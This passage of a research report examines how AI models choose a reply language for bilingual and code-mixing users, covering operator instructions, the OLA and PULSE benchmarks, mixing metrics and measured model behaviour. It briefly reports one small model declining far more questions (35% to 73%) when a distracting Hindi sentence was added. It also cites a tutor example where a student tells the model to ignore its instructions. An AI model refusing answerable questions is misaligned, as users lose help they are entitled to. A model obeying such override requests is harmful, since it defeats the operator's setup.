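After the first of these, the assistant might say *Yeh lijiye, ab draft zyada polite hai* ("Here you are, the draft is more polite now"). The user has already used both English words, so the remark satisfies clauses 5 and 6. Under a rule that simply followed the language of the latest message, the assistant would have translated the email into Hindi, even though the user only wanted it to be more polite.

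For the second message, the choice of script is unclear because clause 5 keeps the user's script only in text that the user reads, and the manager will read the email. Formal Hindi is normally written in Devanagari, but a manager who gets Hindi messages from colleagues may be used to Latin letters. The assistant could write the email in Devanagari and offer a version in Latin letters.

### When an operator requires one language

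Suppose an operator's instructions include "respond in formal English", and a user writes in French. The operator may have been thinking about formality and assumed that everyone would write in English, or may want English whatever language the user writes in. The assistant can't apply clause 1 until it has decided which the operator meant.

OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and the rest of the operator's instructions will often make that intent clear. If the product is for practising business English, the reply should be in English. If it takes bookings for a hotel with guests from abroad, the operator would probably have asked for formal French. Without such a clue, the assistant can give a short answer formally in both languages, which satisfies either reading. A long answer should be in English, following the literal wording,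 with a sentence in French offering to translate it.

The instruction "Reply only in English, whatever language the customer uses" leaves no such doubt. OpenAI gives a comparable example in which a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints, and the tutor should keep doing so even when a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. A customer who asks this operator's assistant for Hindi should likewise still get English. The operator may have a good reason. For example, the staff who check the conversations may read only English, or the operator may doubt the quality of the model's Hindi.

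An operator's English-only instruction applies only to what the assistant writes. The assistant should still understand a customer's Hindi and tell them plainly that it can reply only in English here. Adding that one sentence in Hindi would break the letter of the instruction, but few operators would mind a customer learning why the replies are in English.

An instruction to reply in English may not cover everything the assistant writes. If a florist's customer wants a Hindi message on a card for their grandmother, the card is part of the order, and the florist would surely rather have the assistant write it in Hindi than lose the sale.

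OpenAI gives developers this much freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too heavily to lose out to competitors. That argument is reasonable for a florist but much weaker for a hospital or a benefits office, because people can't go elsewhere and the harm falls on those who read English least well. OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, and encourages but doesn't require other developers to do the same. A sensible exception to clause 1 would let the assistant repeat an urgent warning, such as not to give a child aspirin, in the user's language. This exception rests on a judgement about how much an operator's control matters, and it assumes that the model can write the warning correctly.

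### When the user switches only to quote someone

Quotations are easy to handle when they are short, like the manager's *kal tak chahiye*. This one is longer:

> Mom texted "beta khana kha liya? ghar kab aa rahe ho, sab wait kar rahe hain". What do I say, I'm stuck at work till 9

The mother is asking whether her child has eaten and when they will be home, because everyone is waiting. Clause 4 excludes the quotation, and the user wrote everything else in English, so the assistant's remarks should be in English too. An assistant that counted every word in the message would reply in Hindi, because more than half of the words are the mother's.

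The suggested text to the mother is a different matter. Clause 2 applies to it, and the quotation is now the best evidence available, since it shows which language she uses with her child and in which script. The assistant might suggest:

> Office mein 9 baje tak kaam hai. Aap log khana kha lijiye.

It means "There's work at the office till 9. You all go ahead and eat." The same fourteen words therefore determine only one half of the reply.

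If the mother had added *Hindi mein likho* ("write in Hindi"), the assistant would still address the user in English, because a quoted instruction has no authority over it under OpenAI's ranking. Her request would still be a very good reason to write to her in Hindi.

People often leave out quotation marks when they type. *Mom texted* would then be the main sign that the next words aren't the user's, and the end of the quotation would be harder to find. Here, the switch back to English shows where it ends. If the user had continued in Hindi after their mother's words, the assistant might not be able to tell whose Hindi it was, and if it guessed wrong, it would address the user in the wrong language. The text to the mother would be in Hindi either way.

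## How can the choice of language be tested?

To test whether a model follows a rule like this one, a developer needs to know which language each reply is in and which it should have been in. People who know both languages can judge this well but slowly, so researchers mostly use software. The software's mistakes can distort a score, and a model can also score well by following a very simple pattern. Most of the tools below come from work on Korean-English and Hindi-English.

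### Identifying the language of a reply

Oh and colleagues test the choice between Korean and English in their benchmark, OLA. They split each reply into sentences, identify the language of each with a program called fastText, and count the most common language as the language of the reply. A mostly Korean reply with one English sentence therefore counts as Korean. The method is deliberately lenient, because a reply that keeps a name or technical term from the question may be handling the mixture well.

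A majority vote can go wrong when the reply contains text the user asked for. Suppose someone asks in Korean for a revision of a two-sentence English note, and the assistant adds three sentences in Korean about its changes. Most of the reply is then in Korean, so it would fail even if it was good. To prevent this, GPT-4o first separates the remarks from the requested text, and fastText checks only the requested text. Oh and colleagues inspected 652 of these replies by hand and found five errors. But the remarks aren't scored, so a model could explain its changes in a language the user can't read and still pass.

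Korean and English are easy to tell apart because they use different scripts. Hindi in Latin letters is harder to identify, and *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* describes research on identifying romanized languages as relatively scarce. Short, mixed sentences add to the difficulty. In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) examined a widely used identifier trained on whole sentences. It gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for sentences but only 0.31 for single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

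Training a similar identifier on single words as well as sentences raised the average score for words to 0.50 and hardly changed the score for sentences. Mixed sentences were still difficult. On a sample that included Hindi-English and Turkish-German, the original identifier's top two languages were the correct pair only 22% of the time. The new identifier reached 39%, whether it used this method or set aside the words of the main language before looking for another. A test of Hindi-English replies that relied on such software would first need to be checked by hand.

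### Finding the matrix language

Labelling every word correctly would still not identify the response language, which depends on grammar. An assistant might write:

> Meeting reschedule karne ka email draft ready hai.

This means "The draft email for rescheduling the meeting is ready." Five of the eight words are English, but the grammar is Hindi. *Karne ka* links the rescheduling to the email, and the verb *hai* ("is") comes last. A program that counted words would classify this reply as English.

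The detector in PULSE, a benchmark by Jang and colleagues, uses grammatical evidence instead. It first checks whether a reply contains one language or two. If there are two, it looks for signs of which one supplies the grammatical structure, such as Korean verb endings or an English verb marked for tense. It then labels the reply as Korean only, English only, Korean with English words, English with Korean words, or undetermined.

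Jang and colleagues had two linguists label 100 replies, 20 from each of the detector's categories. The linguists agreed on 95. The detector's labels matched one linguist's on 75 replies and the other's on 77. On the 80 replies the detector could classify, its labels matched each linguist's 93.75% of the time. All of its errors on those 80 were on mixed replies, where it got 35 out of 40 right.

The 75% and 77% don't measure the detector's accuracy in ordinary use, because undetermined replies made up a fifth of the sample by design. Which replies it failed to classify matters more, because PULSE counts every undetermined reply as a failure. Both linguists labelled 16 of the 20 undetermined replies as Korean, with or without English words, so PULSE may underrate a model that correctly answers in Korean. Anyone who reports a score should also say how many replies the detector left undetermined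 for each language.

Detecting the matrix language of speech is harder still. *Methods for Automatic Matrix Language Determination of Code-Switched Speech* (Iakovenko and Hain, 2024) compared matrix-language detectors with ordinary language identification on English-Mandarin and English-Spanish recordings. The detectors did better, but scored only 60% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They also chose Mandarin or Spanish as the matrix language more often, while ordinary identification favoured English. A developer who tested a voice assistant with ordinary identification could therefore overestimate how often it replied in English.

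### The code-mixing index

The code-mixing index measures how much a text mixes languages. If a text has *n* words, of which *u* belong to no particular language (names, for example) and *m* belong to the most frequent language, the index is

100 × (1 − *m* / (*n* − *u*)).

It is 0 for a text in one language and can reach 50 when there are two. *Mujhe kal ki meeting reschedule karni hai, can you draft a mail to my manager?* has 15 words, 5 Hindi and 10 English, so its index is 100 × (1 − 10/15) = 33.3. Calculating it for each clause gives a different picture:

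| Text | Hindi words | English words | Index | Matrix language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 5 | 10 | 33.3 | None for the message as a whole |
| *Mujhe … hai* | 5 | 2 | 28.6 | Hindi |
| "can you … manager?" | 0 | 8 | 0 | English |

The figure of 33.3 doesn't show that the first clause has a Hindi frame. A message with 10 Hindi words and 5 English ones would have the same index, as would the same 15 words in random order. The index also depends on what counts as borrowing. If *meeting* is counted as an everyday Hindi word, the message has 6 Hindi words and 9 English ones, and the index rises to 40.

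Kodali (2025), in *Computationally Code-Mixing Bahut Challanging Hai*, proposes a measure that partly accounts for grammar. For each part of speech, it subtracts the number of words in one language from the number in the other and divides by the total. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means an even split. In the first clause of the message about the meeting, the pronoun, the postposition *ki* and the auxiliary *hai* are all Hindi, while the noun *meeting* is English, so these categories score at opposite ends of the scale, as one would expect of English words in a Hindi frame. But over the whole message, *hai* and "can" cancel out, as do *ki* and "to", so this measure also works best one clause at a time.

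### Does the index show whether mixing sounds natural?

Kodali also tested whether such measures match bilinguals' judgements of acceptability, or how natural a mixed sentence sounds. The dataset has 16,642 Hindi-English sentences. Software generated 10,726 from pairs of translated sentences, and the other 5,916 came from Twitter. Three raters scored each sentence from 1 to 5. The raters were students who spoke Hindi as their mother tongue and had studied both languages at school.

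The index had almost no relationship with the ratings. Its correlation with the average rating was 0.03 for the generated sentences and 0.00 for the tweets, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlations for the part-of-speech measure were similar (0.04 and 0.01). Generated sentences with more switches tended to get slightly lower ratings (−0.22), but the number of switches had almost no correlation with the ratings of the tweets. Even a model that combined several measures with sentence length explained less than a tenth of the variation in ratings.

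The result for tweets is partly due to how the researchers prepared them. To get enough unnatural examples, they damaged some tweets by deleting words, swapping them or translating a passage back and forth. Swapping two words can ruin a sentence without changing its index. But the index did hardly any better on the generated sentences, which they hadn't damaged this way.

Three of Kodali's examples show why a high or low index is uninformative:

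| Sentence | Index | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| *Main code-mixing par research karta hoon* | 33.3 | Natural |
| I do *shodhkarya* on code-mixing | 20 | Grammatical but unnatural |
| *Main* conduct research code-mixing *par* | 40 | Unacceptable |

All three are attempts at "I conduct research on code-mixing". The second replaces the everyday word "research" with a formal Hindi one, and the third puts Hindi words into a sentence that follows neither language's grammar.

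The index was designed to measure the amount of mixing, so a developer could use it to check that an assistant mixes no more than its user does. Kodali found that the probability a multilingual language model assigned to a sentence was a better guide to naturalness, with correlations of up to 0.45 in magnitude. Models trained on the ratings did better still, predicting them more closely than the raters agreed with each other. But these models learned from isolated sentences, and a natural Hindi-English sentence can still be the wrong reply to someone who wanted English.

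Comparing a reply with a model answer is also unreliable, because there are many good ways to mix languages. *Yeh raha draft* and "Here's the draft, *check kar lijiye*" have only one word in common, yet either could suit the same user. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (Heredia, Labaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard measures of this kind did not correlate with people's judgements of Spanish-English sentences. A language model's judgements matched people's somewhat better, but agreement was still limited. For the human judgements, 14 people made 3,150 choices between pairs of sentences without knowing who or what had written them. They chose sentences by real bilinguals most often. A developer could use the same blind comparison for an assistant's replies, as long as the judges also saw the conversation.

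### The user-aware pass rate

PULSE scores a model by its user-aware pass rate, the percentage of replies that follow Jang and colleagues' rule. Under this rule, the model should reply in the user's L1 if their L2 is at a limited or working level, and in the question's matrix language if their L2 is at a native level. The benchmark has equal numbers of users at the three levels, and at each level half have Korean as their L1 and half have English.

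Because of this balance, a model can get a respectable score without adapting to anyone. Consider one that always follows the question's matrix language. It passes every time with native-level users, who make up a third of the cases. With everyone else it passes only when the question happens to be in the user's L1, which is half the time. Its score is

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, or 66.7%.

A model that always uses the person's L1 passes every time with limited and working users, and half the time with native-level ones:

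2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6, or 83.3%.

| Habit | Limited or working L2 | Native-level L2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reply in Korean | 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Always follow the question | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Always use the user's L1 | 100% | 50% | 83.3% |

A score of 65% is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about its users. A score of 83% could mean it recognizes each user's first language but ignores their proficiency and the question. These baselines assume that the detector labels every reply correctly, so in practice either behavior would probably score a little lower.

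The baseline scores also depend on who the users are. If a proportion *f* of them have a native-level L2, answering in the question's language scores (1 + *f*)/2 and answering in the L1 scores 1 − *f*/2. The two are equal when half the users are native-level. At 80%, answering in the question's language scores 90% and answering in the L1 only 60%. A developer therefore can't assume that the baseline with the better score on PULSE will suit their own users.

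Scores on two groups of cases are more informative than the overall score. In both groups, users ask questions framed in their second language (L2), but one group has limited L2 proficiency and the other is at native level. A model that always follows the language of the question fails every case in the first group, while one that always uses the user's first language fails every case in the second. To score well on both, a model has to base its choice on both the user and the question.

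The benchmark's standard is weakest for native-level users. In Jang and colleagues' survey of bilinguals, only 61.4% of the choices for these users fitted the rule, and participants selected 31.5% of the replies that PULSE would have failed. A model may therefore lose points here for replies that many bilinguals would accept.

### Changing one thing at a time

PULSE's most useful feature is that it puts the same question to a model with different users. A fuller test could do the same with the task, the conversation so far and the reader of any requested text. For the message about the meeting, the candidate rule would give these results:

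| What the test adds | The email | The assistant's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | English | English |
| Earlier messages mostly in Hindi | English | Hindi |
| The user has said that the manager reads only Hindi | Hindi | English |
| The user has said that they find English hard | English | Hindi |
| The user has a Tamil name | English | English |

The last row is a control. If a Tamil name changes the language of the reply, the assistant is guessing from ethnicity.

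The test should score related versions together and count a pass only if the model gets all of them right. A model that always wrote in English would get the first and last rows right but fail every comparison in which the language should change. If PULSE paired a Korean speaker and an English speaker who ask the same question and both have a limited second language, a model that always answered in the language of the question would score zero instead of 50%.

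Neither benchmark could score this example properly. PULSE's detector assigns one matrix language to the whole reply, which doesn't suit Hindi remarks followed by an English email. OLA separates the two parts but checks only one of them. A better test would separate them and check both, including their script and formality. It would also need a way to score a clarifying question such as "Does your manager read English or Hindi?" Both benchmarks would score that question by its language, regardless of whether it was worth asking.

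### Real conversations and real users

OLA tests one message at a time. PULSE adds an earlier conversation, but GPT-5.4-mini wrote all of these conversations, under instructions to include clues to the user's languages and proficiency in each one. In a typical conversation, a friendly speaker asks the user about everyday communication, and the user mentions what they find easy or tiring. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe may give no such clues, so a model could do well on PULSE and still guess badly with real users, or guess when it should not.

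Real messages would also give a test a more realistic mix of cases. OLA's mixed questions switch languages within a sentence, but the students in Curaçao and Aruba mostly switched between messages. A test for users like them should consist mainly of switches between messages, with some pasted text, quotations and misspellings. Developers would need people's consent to use their conversations, and would have to remove private details without removing the evidence about language.

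A test should continue after the first reply. If a user writes "Please reply in Hindi from now on" and then asks two questions in English, an assistant that follows the language of the latest message will wrongly answer in English. A single-message test can't detect this error, but a scripted conversation can. Users also tend to copy a bot's mixing, so an assistant may draw them into a language they wouldn't have chosen. Testing for that requires live conversations.

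People from the community the assistant is meant to serve should rate its replies. No native English speakers checked PULSE's standard, and Oh and colleagues had no native speakers check which replies people would expect in their Chinese and Indonesian versions. Ideally, raters would judge replies to messages they wrote themselves. They should say separately whether the language was right, whether the wording was natural and whether anything felt patronizing.

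A test should also keep the requests that people disagree about, which OLA dropped. If six out of ten bilinguals expect English and four expect Hindi, the test could give an English reply 0.6 points and a Hindi reply 0.4. No reply could then earn full marks, which reflects the disagreement about the right language.

Developers should report results separately for each language pair and dialect. If a model scores 95% on 900 Spanish-English messages and 40% on 100 Papiamentu-English ones, its overall score is 89.5%, which looks good despite the serious failure on Papiamentu-English. Small groups also need enough messages, because a score of 40% on only 100 messages has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

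### Is the answer any good?

Both benchmarks would pass a wrong answer if it was in the right language. Mixing languages in a question can also make answers worse. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) replaced nouns in English test questions with Arabic, German, French or Chinese ones. The accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 70% to 66% with Arabic or German nouns and to 67% with Chinese ones.

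To find the cause of a wrong answer, a test can ask a model each question in English and in a Hindi-English mix, and request each answer in both languages. If the answers to the mixed questions are worse in both reply languages, the model probably had trouble understanding the questions. If they are worse only in Hindi, the model more likely had trouble writing Hindi. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* covers part of this by comparing answers to mixed and English versions of the same questions. It also has native speakers rate how natural model-generated mixed text is, and reports those ratings alongside the code-mixing index.

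A developer should count the replies that are both correct and in the right language, because a user needs both in the same reply. Separate averages don't give this number. If 90% of replies are in the right language and 80% are correct, the proportion that are both could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

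## What do current models do?

Most models can write in whichever language a user names, but they are much worse at working out the right one from a message that mixes languages. The most direct evidence comes from Korean-English tests, and most of the models tested already have newer versions.

### From too much English to too little

The blog post *ChatGPT understands, but largely does not generate Spanglish (and other code-mixed) text* reports that the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT understood Spanglish and Franglais (French mixed with English) but could hardly write either. When the blogger asked for one of them, ChatGPT mostly wrote in a single language and still described the result as a mixture. One reader gave it an opening line in Spanglish to continue. The first attempt had "I usually" in an otherwise Spanish sentence, and later attempts were all Spanish. The post suggests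 that ChatGPT had seen little mixed text in training, or that human raters had marked down mixed replies, but it doesn't test either explanation. Another reader later found the task fairly easy for GPT-4 with some nudging.

By 2026, models could write mixed text at length. In *CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote Chinese-English stories from 807 prompts and chose where to switch languages. Two language models then judged whether each switch suited the character and the moment, and what it added. Jiang and colleagues call the models' competence "meaningful but uneven". Because a prompt for a bilingual story invites mixing, the results don't show how these models would answer a bilingual user.

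A model that can write a language may still not use it when it should. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), Marchisio, Ko and colleagues call this failure language confusion. Their Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages. In one part, the model should reply in the language of the prompt. In the other, the prompt is in English but includes an instruction such as "Reply in Turkish". A reply fails if even one line is in the wrong language. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

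| Model | Korean prompts | Average across the 15 prompt languages | English prompts that name another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 64% | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Llama 3 failed mainly because it tended to answer in English. The next version, Llama 3.1, almost entirely stopped doing this when the prompt was in another language, so a developer can greatly change this behaviour in one release. All four models are now several generations old.

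Researchers still use the benchmark. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) argues that it measures something more basic than the quality of an answer, since nobody can judge a model's Turkish when the model replies in English. But the benchmark doesn't cover users who mix languages without saying which one they want.

### Replies to mixed questions

Oh and colleagues tested that case in early 2026 on five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and three open models with 32 billion parameters each (Qwen 2.5, EXAONE 4 and OLMo 3.1). The models replied in the expected language 60.9% to 85.8% of the time on questions that mixed Korean and English within a sentence, and 57.9% to 68.0% of the time on instruction-content mismatches. When explicitly told which language to use, all five replied in it almost every time. The models could therefore write in the expected language but often failed to infer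 which one it was.

The lower scores overstate how well those models choose a language. Of the 537 mixed questions, 279 had a Korean frame, so a model that always replied in Korean would pass 52% of them. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 came close to doing that, answering every Korean-framed question in Korean but at most about a quarter of the English-framed ones in English.

The researchers found the same bias when they put Chinese or Indonesian words into English questions. The table shows how often each model gave the expected English reply:

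| Model | English with Korean words | English with Chinese words | English with Indonesian words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 8.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 79.4% | 44.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for Korean, by up to 3.5 percentage points, but the pattern is the same. The two proprietary models did worse than all three open ones on the Korean-English questions, so a generally stronger model isn't necessarily better at choosing a language.

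If an English speaker used a couple of Chinese words in a question, GPT-5.1 would usually have answered entirely in Chinese, the opposite of what Llama 3 did in 2024. The Mandarin speaker in Zhu and Zhao's interviews sensibly avoided putting Chinese words into English prompts for this reason.

When models answered English-framed questions in the wrong language, they usually did so from the first sentence and rarely switched to English partway through. Some replies began in English and then switched. For example, when a question used the Korean words for artificial intelligence, healthcare and finance, GPT-5.1 wrote an introduction in English and continued in Korean.

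Some replies in the right language had other faults. About 5% of replies to Korean-framed questions contained a sentence in an unrelated third language. In one Korean answer, OLMo 3.1 wrote part of the word for "colonialism" in Cyrillic letters. Models also used stiff Korean, such as a literal translation of "challenge" where Koreans would use the English loanword. OLA still counts such replies as correct.

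### Which cues do models follow?

Oh and colleagues looked for features of the English-framed questions that predicted the language of the reply. They left out the Korean-framed questions because almost all the replies to those were in Korean.

Researchers found that models replied in Korean more often when a larger share of the letters in a question were Korean. Models were also more likely to reply in the language of the question's last word, whatever its role in the sentence. The first word had no such effect. The question about warm-up sets ends with "before the main 운동" ("exercise"), so it is the kind that tends to get a Korean reply, even though its grammar is English. Adding "session" to the end would keep the grammar English but might change the language of the reply.

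These are correlations, and the two cues may overlap, since a question that ends in Korean may also contain more Korean. A test could separate them by moving the same Korean phrase to different places in a sentence.

A foreign sentence at the start of a prompt can also change the language of the reply, so the last word can't be the only cue. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, gave five small models 500 trivia questions in English. Before each question they put a Hindi sentence saying that the sentence itself was irrelevant and should be ignored. Llama-3.1-8B used Devanagari in 58% of its answers. The other four models, including a smaller Llama model with the same tokenizer, did so in at most 1.2%.

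Of the 148 affected questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, it also answered 120 correctly with it, for example by writing "Colombia" in Devanagari. Qwen-2.5-3B never used Devanagari, but the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 35% to 73%. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, but their differences still suggest that a cue that strongly affects one model may hardly affect another.

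These findings don't give a firm prediction for the Hindi-English message about rescheduling a meeting. The message is entirely in Latin letters, so the share of each script can't help predict the reply language. The last word, *manager*, favours an English reply. But the bias away from English also appeared with Indonesian, which uses Latin letters, and that bias would favour a Hindi reply.

### How post-training changed the bias

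Developers build an assistant in stages. A base model learns only to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant, usually by having it imitate good replies and favour the kind people prefer. Some models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics.

Oh and colleagues compared these stages in the Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3 families. Training on good and preferred replies made the models reply in Korean more often, including when they should have used English. Models also trained on problems with checkable answers moved partly back towards English. The researchers suggest this is because the last stage rewards correct answers, which a model may produce more reliably in English. They did not test this explanation, and two families are too few to show a general pattern.

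Post-training also made stray letters more common. The table gives the percentage of replies to Korean-framed questions with characters from an unrelated script, such as Cyrillic or Japanese:

| Stage | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| After training on good and preferred replies | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| With reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 10.3% | 9.4% |

So the models that had partly returned to English also had the most trouble keeping their Korean free of other scripts.

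Marchisio and colleagues found in 2024 that base models, and assistants post-trained mainly on English, were especially prone to language confusion. Post-training can therefore reduce one error and add another, probably depending on the languages of its examples. Oh and colleagues suspect that too many of the mixed messages in training data have non-English replies. Developers may also have overcorrected, training models so hard not to answer Korean prompts in English that the models learned to treat any Korean in a message as a reason to reply in Korean. Neither study tested this.

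### Do models adapt to the user?

In PULSE, Jang and colleagues count a Korean reply to an English-framed question as the right choice when the user is a Korean speaker with limited English. They test whether models use clues in an earlier conversation to recognize these users and reply in Korean.

EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, two fairly small open models, passed about 64% and 65% of cases, respectively, across the two Korean-English test sets. Always replying in the question's matrix language would score 66.7%, so neither model gained anything overall from information about the user.

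On general questions with a Korean frame, EXAONE gave a suitable reply to only 2.0% of English speakers with limited Korean and 2.1% of those with working Korean. On English-framed questions, it did so for 19.2% of Korean speakers with limited English and 19.0% of those with working English. A user who had just explained that long Korean texts were hard to follow would almost certainly have received another long Korean text.

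The models' replies varied slightly with users' first language. EXAONE framed somewhat more of its replies in English for English speakers than for Korean speakers who asked the same questions. But users with the same first language got nearly the same mix of replies whether their second language was limited or native-level. Qwen behaved similarly.

PULSE and OLA both find that the question has the most influence on the language of a model's reply, but their results differ for English-framed questions. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B mostly answered these in English in PULSE, while EXAONE 4 did so only about half the time in OLA. The general questions in PULSE come from OLA, but the models differ in size and generation, and PULSE adds an earlier conversation and uses another method to identify the language of a reply. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that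 a bias found in one model will appear in the next, or even in the same model under a different test.

Scores were lower when neither language was English. On Korean-Chinese questions, EXAONE passed 55.1% of cases and Qwen 48.8%. Qwen did worst on Korean-framed questions about Chinese culture, passing 27.3%. Even a model that always replied in Chinese would have passed a third of those, so some of Qwen's replies were probably in another language or in a mixture that the detector couldn't classify. The researchers adapted the detector to this language pair but checked it against human labels only for Korean and English.

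GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model, was tested only with instructions that explained the rule. Its pass rate was 63.2% when it had to infer the user's languages itself, so the problem isn't confined to small or old models.

### Do models copy a user's style?

Within one language, models often copy the style of a conversation more closely than people do. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on English dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday conversations written by learners of English. Each model took over one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on, and the researchers compared its lines with the original ones.

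They measured several kinds of convergence. For length, they used the formula

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the lengths of a reply and the turn before it. Two turns of 10 words score 1, while a 30-word reply to a 10-word turn scores 0.5. They also measured how many of the reply's words had already appeared in the previous turn.

Testing 16 models on three sets of dialogues gave 48 comparisons for each measure. The models converged significantly more than the original speakers in 62.5% of the comparisons for length and 79.2% of those for reusing words. Instruction-tuned models, the versions trained to act as assistants, generally converged less than base models and were often closer to people. The exception was proper nouns, which instruction-tuned models repeated from the previous turn more than people did.

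The result for length is weaker than it sounds. In the films and interviews, the original lines didn't match the length of the previous turn significantly better than randomly chosen lines did, so there was little human convergence for the models to exceed. The researchers also cut off the models' replies at 40 tokens, which ruled out the long answers that assistants often give.

Some apparent convergence is also a side effect of using a type of word rarely, rather than a sign that the model adapted to the other speaker. After "I will take ten", the original speaker asked, "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" A Llama base model asked, "Do you want them delivered?" The model's line counts as more similar to "I will take ten" in its use of quantifiers because neither contains a word such as "some".

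Blevins and colleagues think models converge for a different reason than people do. A base model learns to continue documents, which usually keep to one style, so it tends to continue in the style it finds. This explanation fits the finding that base models converged most, but the study didn't test it directly.

A model may copy a user's words without using their dialect. The deployed chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested in 2026 hardly used any African American English grammar when replying to messages written in it. The dialogues were also all in English, so we can't tell from them whether a model that copies style more strongly would mix languages more.

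### Tests of newer models

OLA's most striking results come from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5, EXAONE 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 also have newer versions. The bias away from English may or may not have shrunk since early 2026. More recent studies mostly test whether a model keeps to a language it has been told to use. Bush and colleagues, for example, instructed GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick to follow each student's language, so their study doesn't show what these models do by default.

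Sharma and colleagues tested whether four models could write Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters when told to. They gave each model 142 English questions and answers to rewrite. An answer failed if it contained any native script, was an exact copy of the English, was empty or got stuck repeating itself. The table shows how many failed:

| Model | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
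| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4 | 16 | 20 |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, it usually switched to native script, sometimes for whole paragraphs. It is older than Gemini 3 Pro, so its failures are weak evidence about Google's current models. Qwen never used native script but often returned the English unchanged.

Native speakers also scored 72 of the answers, each out of 12 points. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30, mainly because GPT-5.5's answers sounded more natural and suited the situation better. Only one person rated each language, and the researchers had deliberately included many problem cases, so the gap may not hold for ordinary requests.

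Models may choose the wrong script when nobody specifies one. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* reports that many models used Devanagari in Hindi-English text, which people usually type in Latin letters. The text was otherwise accurate and natural.

Following a language instruction is harder when the model has many other things to do. In *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026), each model ran a simulated general store in Delhi for 30 days. Among other tasks, it had to order goods by e-mail from suppliers who each read only English, only Hindi or only Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English, here in Latin letters). The model's instructions listed every supplier's language. If an e-mail was in the wrong language, the supplier refused it and the shop got no goods.

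The recent open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B never made this mistake with English suppliers, but Qwen lost 19% of its Hinglish e-mails and Gemma lost 42% of its Hindi ones. In OLA, models passed almost every time when the instruction came with the question. Here they had to look up each reader's language in a long list while tracking stock, prices and staff. An assistant writing to a user's landlord or grandmother has a similar task, because the right language depends on a detail that may have come up much earlier.

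The simulated customers at the counter got about equally good service in all three languages. The model was replying directly to their words, whereas for an e-mail it had to recall who the reader was. The shop's manager could also send one message to several suppliers, so some of the refusals may have come from a single e-mail to people who read different languages.

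## How can a model be trained to choose better?

A developer can try to correct a model's choice of language with instructions or further training. Instructions take little effort to write, but they help some models and make others worse. Training works more consistently, though its results depend on the examples used and what the scoring rewards. Most of the evidence concerns Korean-English, with some from Indian languages and African American English.

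### Telling the model how to choose

Oh and colleagues put a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They instructed the model to answer a mixed question in the question's matrix language and to follow the task in an instruction-content mismatch. A longer version added four examples. The table shows how often each model gave the expected English reply to an English-framed question containing Korean words.

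| Model | No rule | Rule | Rule and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 57.4% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2% | 26.0% | 2.7% |

The rule nearly solved the problem for Gemini but made Qwen far worse. Its wording may have contributed to Qwen's results, since it uses linguists' terms such as "Matrix Language Frame (MLF) principle", and a model that misapplies a rule can be wrong more consistently than one without a rule. The rule didn't help even Gemini with Korean instructions about English texts, where the pass rate fell from 69.8% to 66.6%. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) similarly found that a simple system prompt had limited effect on models' default choices when users changed language between messages.

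Oh and colleagues also asked models to name the reply language and briefly justify it before answering. Most models then did substantially worse on mixed questions. About 92% of replies were in the language the model had just named, so the errors mostly came from choosing the wrong language.

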